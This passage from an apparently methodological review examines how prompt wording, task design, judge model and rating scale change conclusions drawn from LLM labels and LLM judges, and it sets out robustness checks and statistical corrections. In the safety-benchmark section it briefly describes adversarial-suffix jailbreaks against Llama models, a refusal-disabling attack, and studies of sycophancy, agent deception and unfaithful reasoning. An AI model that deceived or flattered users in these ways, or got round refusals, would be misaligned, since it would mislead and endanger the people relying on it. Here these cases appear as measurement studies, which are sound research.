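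These findings are compatible because we can learn little about the most extreme of many results from their average. Suppose a researcher has 20 prompts, and each has a 10% chance of giving a false positive on any hypothesis. No style of prompt is better than another, so style explains none of the variance. But if the prompts' errors are independent, at least one of the 20 gives a false positive for 88% of the hypotheses.

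The analysis also recorded only two features of each prompt, neither of which was its wording. The effect of a particular phrase on a particular hypothesis would be part of the unexplained variance, which is 85% of the total. Accuracy was a separate predictor, so any benefit a better prompt brought by raising accuracy counted as an effect of accuracy.

The figures for deliberate manipulation cover all 18 models with all their prompts, about 90 to 126 combinations per hypothesis, and some of these models were very weak. With only the seven best models, false positives were possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses and hidden effects for 68.1%. These figures do not separate the effect of rewording prompts from that of switching models, so they do not by themselves support the paper's claim that a handful of rewordings is enough to make almost anything significant.

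For the seven best models, wrong conclusions also clustered on certain hypotheses. Their false positive rate averaged 27%. If all combinations of model and prompt had erred independently, almost every hypothesis would have had at least one false positive, but 30% had none. So among the hypotheses with at least one, about 39% of the combinations produced a false positive (27% divided by 69.7%). An honest researcher who tried only one of these combinations would often have been misled as well.

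### What does "wrong" mean when people disagree?

The researchers calculated all of these rates by treating the human labels as correct. To make this assumption safer, they removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed. In 14 of the 37 tasks, each text had only one human label, so they could not check for disagreement. The range of 31% to 50% is therefore weak evidence about texts that people label differently.

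The paper also reports that the risk was unrelated to how well the human labellers agreed. This is weak evidence that contested tasks are no riskier than others. Most of the tasks with several labellers show perfect agreement only because the disputed texts were removed, and the five with lower agreement are too few to reveal a pattern.

Different combinations of model and prompt led to contradictory conclusions, whether or not the human labels are correct. The labels are needed only to say which conclusion is wrong. At least one combination gave the same conclusion as the human labels for 99.2% of the hypotheses without a significant difference in those labels, and for 96.2% of those with one. Together with the figures for wrong conclusions, this means that at least 93% of all hypotheses were significant under one combination and not significant under another. For at least 64% of the hypotheses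 with a difference in the human labels, some combinations gave a significant result in one direction and others gave one in the opposite direction.

Ludwig and colleagues reject defining a construct as whatever a certain model answers to a certain prompt. This would make the estimate correct by definition, but they argue that every new model would then call every earlier finding into question. They also ask what anyone would have learned if 60% of the combinations of model and prompt gave a positive relationship and 40% a negative one. They think researchers who cannot say what a correct label would be should study the concept from several angles, for example by examining where models and experts disagree.

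Dell and Rambachan define ground truth as the label that results from carefully applying a stated criterion, even if the criterion captures the concept badly. This definition works well for the two forums. Once the researcher has written down whether friendly swearing counts as toxic, the extra flags in forum B are either errors or correct labels, and critics can dispute the criterion itself.

Setting a criterion works less well when the disagreement is between groups of people. In the Brexit tweets, the labellers who were Muslim immigrants saw hate where the others did not. Any criterion for hate speech then has to favour one group's judgement. If one party's supporters write more of the tweets that only the immigrants call hateful, that choice could change which party's supporters appear to post more hate.

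### How the comparison answer changes a ranking

AI developers also draw conclusions from labels, such as which of several models is best. A judge often compares each model's answers with those of one fixed model, because comparing every pair of models is expensive. Every prompt then includes an answer from that fixed model.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used five open models as judges to rank 22 models on 750 requests, with each of the 22 in turn as the comparison model. They compared these rankings with one based on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

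| Judge | Every pair compared | Best comparison model | Worst comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The gap between the best and the worst comparison model was 0.18 to 0.31, at least as large as the 0.18 gap between the best and the worst judge in the first column. With GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, the ranking using the best comparison model put about 174 of the 231 pairs of models in the same order as the human votes, and the ranking using the worst did so for about 139.

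Comparison models of medium strength gave the best rankings, and very strong and very weak ones gave the poorest. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, the worst choice was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those requests didn't help rank the others.

Some of the gap is probably luck, because the best of 22 results partly reflects chance. For every judge, the best comparison model agreed with the human votes better than a comparison of all pairs did, although the full comparison uses far more information. The human ranking is an imperfect reference too, because it comes from different requests. But the worst comparison models also disagreed most with the judges' own full rankings, where the gap was 0.13 to 0.19.

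### Safety results and the grader's prompt

Safety tests are more exposed to this problem because they often report a single number, the share of harmful answers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) sent the 400 harmful requests of a standard test, HarmBench, to six models. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the same answers under 12 prompts. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but they differed in whether they asked the judge to examine each claim separately or give an overall verdict, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

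| Model under test | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest change from rewording alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

DeepSeek V3 always ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 nearly always as the safest, but the order in the middle changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave fewer harmful answers than GLM-5 under one prompt (5.8% against 7.9%) but more under another (16.8% against 15.0%). Zhang did not rerun any prompt, but the third wording gave higher rates of harmful answers than the first two in almost every case, so random variation cannot explain the large shifts.

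Most of the instability comes from the 100 requests for copyrighted text. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. The copyright requests alone could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the average rate over all six models moved. The shared definition described harm as specific information that enables harmful behaviour. This fits instructions for a weapon, but it leaves open whether a long quotation from a novel is harmful. The wording apparently mattered most where the definition gave the judge little guidance. Without human labels, the experiment cannot show which prompt was closest to what the test is meant to measure.

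*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) does include human labels, and its results contain a real case of the two forums. The researchers attacked Llama 2 and Llama 3 with an automated method that adds a string of characters to a harmful request to get past the model's refusal. Eight graders then judged the same 1,040 answers. One researcher also labelled the answers and found almost no difference between the models, while two of the graders found differences in opposite directions. The next table gives the shares of harmful answers found and of harmless answers flagged, calculated from the published counts.

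| Grader | Measure | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Harmful answers | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | Measured rate | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| | Harmful answers found | 77% | 38% |
| | Harmless answers flagged | 1.2% | 0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Measured rate | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| | Harmful answers found | 32% | 23% |
| | Harmless answers flagged | 2.2% | 6.9% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's harmful answers, mostly fake news and fake reviews, so Llama 3 looked safer. OpenAI's moderation software flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly of requests to help build bombs or other weapons, so Llama 3 looked less safe. Only the second difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

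Both of these graders are classifiers with fixed criteria. The other six graders, including GPT-4o with four different prompts, rated the two models within one point of each other. So in this experiment, the choice of software changed the conclusion, but the choice of prompt did not. The cutoff that researchers choose after grading also mattered. When GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5, the harm rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as harmful, and 1.3% if only 5s did.

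Readers of safety papers often cannot tell which criterion was used to calculate a result. Of the 76 papers on attacks of this kind that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a case in which the choice of grader changed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. Under fixed rules, attacks succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

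### When the graders measure different things

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 cases in which 12 models had changed an answer to match a misleading hint. Three methods were used to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The share of cases judged faithful was 74.4% with simple text matching, 82.6% with text matching followed by a panel of three models, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 alone. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude.

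The comparison between kinds of hint also reversed. With the panel, reasoning was more often faithful when the hint was a user's opinion (97%) than when it was information about the grading (81%). With Claude, it was less often faithful for user opinions (54%) than for grading information (78%). The text matching that preceded the panel accepted any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. Reasoning that mentions the user's opinion and then argues independently for the same answer passes the first test and may fail the second. Both graders could be right under their own definitions of faithfulness, so the conclusion of a paper that reports only one of them depends on which definition it uses.

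### Which conclusions survive?

Many comparisons hold when the grader changes, usually because the difference is large. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, a second attack, which disables refusals inside the model, outperformed the first by 58 to 91 percentage points under all eight graders. The formula for the two forums predicts this. If 50% of the posts in forum B were toxic, the model would measure a gap of 26 points instead of the true 30, and would still correctly show which forum is worse.

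Two judges can also agree on a trend while giving different rates. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek labelled 6.7% of a set of answers sycophantic, meaning that they flattered the user's mistaken belief, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 35.3% of the same answers sycophantic. The judges differed on evasive answers that neither endorsed nor corrected the mistake, and GPT-4o-mini also mislabelled some plainly correct answers. But as the researchers pushed the models towards flattery, the rates from both judges followed curves of largely the same shape.

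*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a similar result for deception by AI agents. With every judge, agents deceived more when told to than when they only had an incentive, and deception succeeded more often when the other side trusted them more. But the measured levels shifted substantially with judges that agreed poorly with people.

Different graders can agree on which group of answers is ahead even when the difference is small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three graders to compare answers that people had preferred with answers they had rejected, to see which agreed more with the user. On one of the three collections, the preferred answers led by only 1.5 to 3.4 points, but all three graders found them ahead. The graders' errors were apparently similar for preferred and rejected answers, so they largely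 cancelled in the comparison. However, all three graders had the same prompt, so this result does not show whether a different definition of agreement would have changed the conclusion.

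## Which checks can be run without reference labels?

A researcher can test whether a finding holds under a different prompt by labeling the texts again with that prompt and comparing the results. Several groups have developed procedures based on this idea that require only more model requests. The procedures differ in what they change (the wording, the task design, the rating scale or the model) and in what the researcher does when the labels disagree.

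### Paraphrases written by software

*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2025) defines two scores, both calculated as Krippendorff's alpha. The intra-prompt score, a rerun baseline, measures how well 30 runs agree when a model labels the same sample of up to 500 texts with one prompt. The inter-prompt score measures agreement between the labels given under different paraphrases of the prompt.

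A program called PEGASUS paraphrases the prompt. Its versions stay close to the original at low temperatures but differ more, and may become garbled, at high ones. The researchers used 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5, generated ten paraphrases at each, and ran every paraphrase three times. They never changed the last sentence of the prompt, which tells the model which codes to answer with.

They tried this on 12 tasks with GPT-3.5, such as finding populism in senators' tweets and placing party manifestos on the left or right. With an unchanged prompt, most tasks scored above 0.8. Agreement between paraphrases fell as the temperature rose, as expected when instructions become garbled. A fall at low temperatures is the warning sign, because those paraphrases still make sense. The four least stable tasks were judging the tone of news articles, judging the tone of short articles only, judging tweets'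 stance on Donald Trump when "none" was an option, and guessing a person's vote from a profile without party or ideology. A newer OpenAI model gave steadier labels on all of these except the voter profiles, which probably contain too little information for a stable answer, however the prompt is worded.

The whole test produced 3.1 million labels and cost $158 at GPT-3.5's prices. Random 2% samples, which cost about $3, showed the same basic trends for most of the tasks.

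Barrie and colleagues set no overall pass mark, but they advise looking into any prompt that scores below 0.8. This threshold is harder to reach for a rare construct, because alpha depends on prevalence. Letting software write the variants prevents the researcher from picking only those that agree. The score does not reflect effects of the answer scale, which never changes, or of labelling several texts at once. In their comparison with human coders, Barrie and colleagues also list high stability as a sign that the construct is valid. That goes too far because, as they note, a stable model may be consistently wrong.

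### Twenty prompts by one author

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* proposes a similar measure, inter-prompt reliability, for prompts written by hand. Each task has 20 prompts, half formal and half conversational, with the same formatting and labels. For each of the 190 pairs of prompts, the researcher calculates the share of texts that get the same label from both, which is one minus the flip rate. The average over all pairs measures how stable the labels are, and the standard deviation shows whether some pairs agree much less than others.

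Unlike kappa, this measure has no correction for chance, so agreement on a rare construct always looks high.

In one test, GPT-4o mini sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. Its accuracy ranged from 54.6% with a prompt that began "If someone asks the following question, what kind of answer are they expecting" to 80.8% with one that began "Examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer". On average, a pair of prompts gave the same label to 71% of the questions.

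The proposed remedy is to label each question by majority vote across several prompts. Agreement between the resulting labels rose to nearly 90% with five prompts and to 95% with ten, and accuracy improved by about 9%. Some of that agreement may come from shared prompts, because two random sets of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts have five in common on average.

The second task was to rate 1,200 political statements on six levels of truthfulness. Pairs of prompts gave identical ratings for only 46% to 71% of the statements. The researcher concludes that labels are more stable when they depend on factual knowledge, but the low standard deviation means only that all pairs agreed about equally badly.

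Both tasks have right answers, so neither shows how much voting would reduce variation in labels of toxicity or political leaning. The researcher expects more variation in interpretive work, such as coding interviews, and when several people write the prompts instead of one.

### A second task design or a second scale

Reiter and colleagues recommend an audit that, unlike paraphrasing, changes the structure of the task. The researcher labels the same texts with the same model under at least two defensible designs that differ in something that could move the decision boundary, such as batching or asking about two constructs together. A researcher who is still choosing a model should repeat the audit for each candidate, because the same change can shift different models' labels in opposite directions.

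The audit can require few extra requests. If the second design puts six texts in each request, it adds 167 requests for every 1,000 texts. The texts whose labels change are also worth reading because they may show a gap in the definition.

Comparing two designs can reveal a problem, but agreement between them doesn't rule one out. In Reiter and colleagues' hate speech results, estimated prevalence had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points across designs. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen designs will differ by less than 2 points about one time in five, wrongly reassuring the researcher. Reiter and colleagues therefore advise studies that report an absolute prevalence to test more designs and publish the whole range.

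Comparisons between groups may be safer if every group gets the same model and prompt. This holds only if the design (the examples, prompt wording and rating scale) affects all groups equally. Researchers can partly test this by calculating the gap between the groups under each design and checking whether it changes.

These checks don't cover the rating scale. Jo and colleagues recommend rerunning the main analysis on at least one other scale, especially when there are no suitable human labels. A second scale doubles the number of requests. The researcher should compare the finding on the two scales, not the individual scores, which change partly because of rounding. The other scale should be one that a competent researcher might have chosen, such as 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 10. If a toxicity finding disappears on a scale from −5 to +5, the negative numbers may be the reason.

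### A budget for prompts, runs and models

The protocol by Camuffo and colleagues combines several of these checks. The researcher decides in advance how many prompts (P), runs per prompt (S) and models from different families (M) to use. The table shows their values for P, S and M and the resulting number of requests per text.

| What the model returns | Minimum P × S × M | Recommended P × S × M | Requests per text |
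| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One category or score | 3 × 10 × 1 | 3–5 × 20 × 2 | 30, or 120–200 |
| Several scores in one answer | 3 × 5 × 1 | 3–5 × 10–15 × 2 | 15, or 60–150 |
| Text, such as an extracted quotation | 3 × 5 × 1 | 3–4 × 10 × 2 | 15, or 60–80 |

For single labels, the researcher takes the most common answer across the runs of each prompt, then across the prompts and finally across the models. For numbers, the researcher takes the median instead. If kappa between the models is below 0.6, Camuffo and colleagues recommend using a method such as Dawid–Skene instead of the most common answer. Dawid–Skene estimates each labeller's reliability from how the labellers agree and gives reliable labellers more weight. A kappa below 0.4 between prompts or models should lead to a redesign or human review.

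The protocol also detects model drift, which the other checks miss. The researcher relabels a fixed set of texts whenever the provider changes the model, so that drift is not mistaken for a real-world change.

The budgets seem to spend too many requests on reruns. In the hate speech results above, runs added very little variation compared with designs. If the effects of the designs are independent, 30 requests per text reduce the variation between designs from 5.7 points to 3.3 when split into three designs with ten runs each, and to 1.8 when split into ten designs with three runs each. Paraphrases usually move labels less than designs do, so adding them would help less. Reruns matter more for models with large random variation, such as GPT-5.4-mini in the test with rewritten safety policies.

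### What averaging removes

Averaging prompts has the same limit as averaging runs of one model, since any error that they share stays whole. How much remains depends on how strongly the prompts' errors are correlated. Suppose that the error in one prompt's score for a text has variance σ², and that the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ. Adding up the variances and covariances of k prompts and dividing by k² gives the error variance of their average:

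(kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Averaging labels over ten prompts leaves 10% of a single prompt's error variance if the prompts' errors are independent. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, ten prompts leave 55% and a hundred leave 50.5%. If every version of the instructions leads the model to count friendly swearing as toxic, the averaged labels will too.

Researchers cannot estimate ρ without reference labels, because they would need to know the errors. When ρ is high, prompts tend to make the same mistakes and agree with one another, so they would look stable on every score described so far.

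This is a problem for one of the arguments for the protocol. Camuffo and colleagues expect that reducing the variance will bring the errors closer to the classical kind that textbook corrections can handle. But averaging shrinks the part of the error that differs between prompts and leaves the part they share. With ρ at 0.5, the shared part is half of the error variance for one prompt and 91% for the average of ten, so the remaining error is smaller but more systematic. Camuffo and colleagues do say that studies testing hypotheses also need some human labels to correct the remaining bias.

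Majority voting across prompts makes the labels of individual posts more stable, but it can also shift the estimate of prevalence. Suppose that each of 100 borderline posts has a 40% chance of being called toxic under a randomly chosen prompt, independently for each prompt. A single prompt labels 40 of them toxic on average. A majority vote of nine prompts labels about 27 toxic, and the number approaches zero as more prompts are added. Averaging the nine prompts' prevalence estimates instead keeps the expected figure at 40.

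### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether different models make more independent mistakes than different prompts for one model. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, labelled three collections of 1,000 items each. In two collections, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a model's label counted as an error if it differed from the majority label.

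Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors into a number of effective votes, which is the inverse of the bracket in the formula above:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

On the first collection, ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such models could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The next table also shows how accurate nine models with the same individual error rates would have been if their errors were independent.

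| Collection | Effective votes | Accuracy of the vote | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 92% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96% |

Kohli stresses that the best single model did as well as the panel or better. But a researcher without reference labels can't tell which model is best, so the fairer comparison is with the average model. On the first collection, the average model was right 67.5% of the time, and the panel did 4.5 points better.

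Unanimous labels were also less reliable than they might seem. On the first collection, all nine models agreed on 319 items, and 91% of those labels matched the human majority. If the models' errors had been independent, close to 100% would have matched.

A third of each collection came from the items on which the hundred people disagreed most. When people are almost evenly split, nine models that all side with the minority are not clearly wrong, so the correlation mixes shared errors with shared readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli's simulation takes some account of how divided people were, but this explained only 7% of the shortfall on the first collection, and a finer breakdown explained at most about a third on any collection.

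If two of three judges are near copies of each other, a two-to-one vote in their favour is really one against one. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method count such agreement twice because they assume judges are independent. Their model adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two vote together. They prove that in some artificial situations, a method that ignores these ties keeps making mistakes however many judges vote, even if each judge is better than chance, while the best method's error rate falls to zero as judges are added. Their method also beat the older ones on three real tasks (relevance, toxicity and summary quality) with ten judges.

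In Kohli's less encouraging test, weighted voting and Dawid–Skene closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. The test did not include the new method. All of these methods also assume that each text has one true label. For a tweet that divides people, they will still return a label, which will reflect whatever leaning the models share.

### Reporting every defensible set-up

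A researcher can publish the results of every set-up instead of averaging them into one. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the decisions that could have been made differently, finds legitimate alternatives for each, removes combinations that make no sense and runs the whole study once for each remaining combination. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, did this for three published studies, one of which used machine learning on texts.

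Another of the three studies asked whether news outlets report more on China in countries that trade more with it. Linde and colleagues varied six decisions, including the keywords used to identify articles about China and the statistical model, which gave 144 combinations. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, but its statistical significance depended on some of the choices, since most but not all of the 95% intervals excluded zero.

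To compare the two forums with equal rates of toxic posts, a researcher might combine five prompts, two scales, two task designs and three models, which gives 60 estimates of the difference between the forums. A specification curve plots these estimates from smallest to largest and marks below each one the choices that produced it. If all the large differences come from prompts that don't mention friendly swearing, this is easy to see on the plot. Labelling 2,000 posts with all 60 set-ups takes 120,000 requests.

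Labelling studies have already built prompt sets of this kind. *Large Language Model Hacking* took prompts from earlier studies where possible, wrote others from the instructions for the original human labellers, and had a model paraphrase some of them, which produced 72 of the 199 prompts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* ran 64 prompts per model and measured their disagreement on each text with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of prompts that give the label. It is 0 when all 64 prompts agree, 0.375 when 48 of them do, and 0.5 at an even split. Researchers could publish this number with every label so that later users can see which texts' labels depend on the prompt.

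Choosing which set-ups to include is difficult. Hardly any of the findings in *Large Language Model Hacking* would pass if they had to hold in every set-up, but those set-ups included very small models that few researchers would defend using. Five paraphrases of one prompt also make it count five times in any average of the results. The share of set-ups that support a finding is not the probability that the finding is true.

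Linde and colleagues point out that researchers can steer the result by choosing which combinations to include. They recommend registering a "mini-multiverse" of the most important combinations before the analysis, which also reduces the cost. A multiverse can still mislead if every set-up shares the same error, because 60 estimates with the same bias look like a robust finding.

### Fixing the prompt before seeing the results

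The checks so far assume that the researcher reports them honestly. Someone who tries 20 prompts and publishes only the one that gave a significant result can make a false finding look like the result of a normal study. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this with p-hacking, in which researchers adjust data and tests until a p-value falls below 0.05, and notes that it can happen unintentionally. It cites advice to report how many prompts failed and how the successful ones differed.

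The usual defence is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. For labels, this would mean fixing the prompts, the models, the scale and the rule for combining answers. Camuffo and colleagues include that rule and the thresholds for human review in their list. A sensible order is to develop the prompt on texts outside the study, register it and only then label the study's texts.

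*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains why preregistration offers weaker protection here than it seems to. Preregistration works because the data do not yet exist, but a public language model can label an existing collection of texts in an afternoon. A researcher could therefore try many prompts in private and register only the one that gave the preferred result. The paper proposes registering the analysis now and running it on the next model to be released, which nobody has been able to try.

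Registering a prompt and then running it on a model released later makes it harder to tune the prompt to one model's quirks, but does not help much against errors that successive models share. If a certain phrase makes today's models count friendly swearing as toxic, it may well do the same in the next one, and the correlations Kohli measured between companies suggest that shared errors are common. The researcher also has to wait for the new model, which may handle the registered prompt badly. A sensible registration would therefore include a test of whether the answers are usable.

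### Can stated confidence replace these checks?

It would be much cheaper to ask the model how sure it is and check only the doubtful labels. Reiter and colleagues tested this in the half of their designs that asked for a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They sorted the labels into ten bands by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with how often the labels agreed with something else:

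expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in band b − agreement rate in band b|

Here n_b is the number of labels in band b and N is the total. If labels with 90% confidence match the human majority 75% of the time, that band contributes a gap of 0.15, weighted by its size.

| What the label should agree with | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- |
| Another run of the same design | 0.07–0.10 |
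| The same model under another design | 0.05–0.06 |
| One human labeller | 0.16–0.22 |
| The majority of human labellers | 0.11–0.16 |

Stated confidence is thus a better guide to whether the model will repeat its label than to whether people would agree with it. Reiter and colleagues also conclude that it does not measure stability across designs, but their figures do not quite support this, because the calibration error is smallest for that comparison. Still, a small calibration error does not make the scores useful for finding unstable labels. If a model reports 85% confidence for every tweet and 85% of its labels stay the same when the design changes, the calibration error is zero, but the scores cannot identify which 15% will change.

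A more serious objection is that asking for confidence changes the labels. It raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points on average. The confidence scores also depend on the batch size. When the models received six tweets at a time, their average confidence in the labels for offensive language fell by 6.6 points for the same tweets, and it fell for all seven models. A researcher who discards labels with confidence below 80% would therefore discard different tweets depending on how many are in each batch.

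Another check is agreement between repeated runs, which needs no extra question. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) ran four models ten times per text and measured certainty as the share of runs that gave the most common label. Over 214,529 labels, the correlation between certainty and correctness was only 0.12. Labels with more than 90% certainty were correct 81% of the time, and those with at most 50% were correct 68% of the time. The correlation was higher for the larger models (0.36 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek V3.1) and absent for Llama 3.2. For a strong model, agreement is a reasonable way to decide which texts a person should read first. Using it to drop texts is a poor idea because the unstable ones are often those people disagree about, and a study of hate speech without them would describe only the clear cases.

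## What can human labels add when humans disagree?

The checks described so far compare model labels only with other model labels, so they miss any error that every set-up shares. People can find such errors by labelling a small random sample of the texts, and several statistical methods use that sample to correct an estimate for the whole collection. These methods treat the human labels as correct, so the meaning of the corrected estimate is less clear when people disagree.

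### Correcting for the model's errors

In forum B, from the earlier example, 20% of the 1,000 posts are toxic, but the model's labels give 25.6%. Human labels for a sample of posts reveal the model's hit rate, also called sensitivity, and its false alarm rate, which is one minus the specificity. Solving the formula for the measured rate then gives

corrected rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

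With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 12%, this is (0.256 − 0.12) / (0.80 − 0.12) = 0.20.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues) recommends this correction for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. In its example, a judge has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%. If half of the answers are correct, the judge will mark 60% as correct, and if 90% are correct, it will mark 84%. The error rates must be measured on the same kind of text as the estimate. Using forum A's false alarm rate of 5% would give forum B a corrected rate of 27%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected rate.

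The hit rate and false alarm rate are uncertain, which adds error to the corrected rate. If people label 200 additional posts from forum B, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the average of the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested real judges on data from Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone on the same budget. One advantage of the correction is that it still works when the share of toxic posts in the human-labelled sample differs from the share in the collection, provided the error rates are the same.

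*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which gets more out of the same human labels and also works for regressions. The researcher first draws texts for human labelling at random, with a known probability π. A statistical model then predicts, from the language model's label and other information, how likely a person is to call each text toxic. Texts outside the sample keep this prediction as their label. Texts in the sample get

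pseudo-label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / π

In forum B, 62.5% of the posts that the model flags are toxic, so the prediction for a flagged post is 0.625. If π is 0.2, a flagged post that a person calls toxic gets a pseudo-label of 0.625 + 0.375 / 0.2 = 2.5, and one that a person calls harmless gets −2.5. The values fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because the prediction error of each sampled post counts five times, once for each post it represents. They make no sense as labels for single posts, but the average over all posts is correct except for chance, and the researcher can use the pseudo-labels in a regression.

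The method gives unbiased results as long as the sampling probabilities are correct. A poor model only widens the margin of error. In 18 labelling tasks from social science, the method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the correct value about as often as they should. If people label 200 of forum B's 1,000 posts, the standard error is about 2.3 points, the same as 290 human labels would give without a model.

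*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) describes confidence-driven inference, which uses the model's stated confidence to find texts it has probably labeled wrong, sends more of those texts to people, and adjusts for the uneven sampling. On politeness, stance and bias, this reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25%. Stated confidence is a poor guide to whether people would agree with a label, but bad confidence scores only make the choice of texts less efficient and don't make the estimate invalid.

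### A test of 21 techniques

*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions and tested 21 ways of using human labels to prevent this. The researchers chose texts for human labelling at random, by taking those where the model stated the lowest confidence, or with a program that predicted the model's errors. They then used the human labels alone, substituted them for the model's labels on those texts, or applied one of the two corrections above. Where a method needed a model, they used a random one, GPT-4o, or whichever did best on the human-labelled texts.

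With 100 human labels and no model, about 10% of the hypotheses without a real difference came out as significant. With uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels, the rate was 30% to 38%, although they used far more labels. Confidence-driven inference brought the rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrections missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points.

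A missed effect is a milder error than a false positive, because it only leaves the researcher without a conclusion. Small human samples miss most effects even without model labels. With 50 human labels per forum, a real difference between 20% and 30% toxic posts would be significant only about one time in five. The uncorrected mixtures find more real differences partly because they find more differences overall, including false ones.

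With 1,000 human labels and no model, the combined risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, compared with 31% to 50% for model labels alone. On average, human labels alone also did better than any correction of the model labels. This is surprising because Gligorić and colleagues guarantee that their method is no less accurate than human labels alone. One possible reason is that the collections were so small that the human labels could cover up to 70% of the texts, which leaves little for a model to add.

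Because the test left out disputed texts, it cannot show how well the techniques work on contested ones.

### Whose labels does the correction aim at?

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, correct a model's labels using human labels that also contain errors. Two people label each sampled text, and an expert reviews a random part of the sample. The researchers use the expert's decisions to correct the two people's labels, then use those to correct the model's. The expert must also review some texts on which the two people agree, because both may have made the same mistake. In simulations and on Wikipedia comments, the error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's decisions alone, as long as the other labels were informative.

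For subjective tasks, Chew and Williams define the true label as the label the chosen review procedure would assign, so the expert is right by definition. Suppose the expert for forum B objects to friendly swearing and would call 27% of the posts toxic. The same correction would move the estimate to 27% instead of 20%, with a similar margin of error. That margin accounts for which posts were sampled but not for which expert was chosen.

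Some disagreement is still error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates four sources of variation in human labels: texts that are hard for everybody, a labeller's lasting tendencies (such as missing sarcasm), a labeller's tiredness on the day, and differences in how people interpret a text. A correction should remove the effects of tiredness, but if it also removes differences in interpretation, a study of how people perceive hate speech loses what it was meant to measure.

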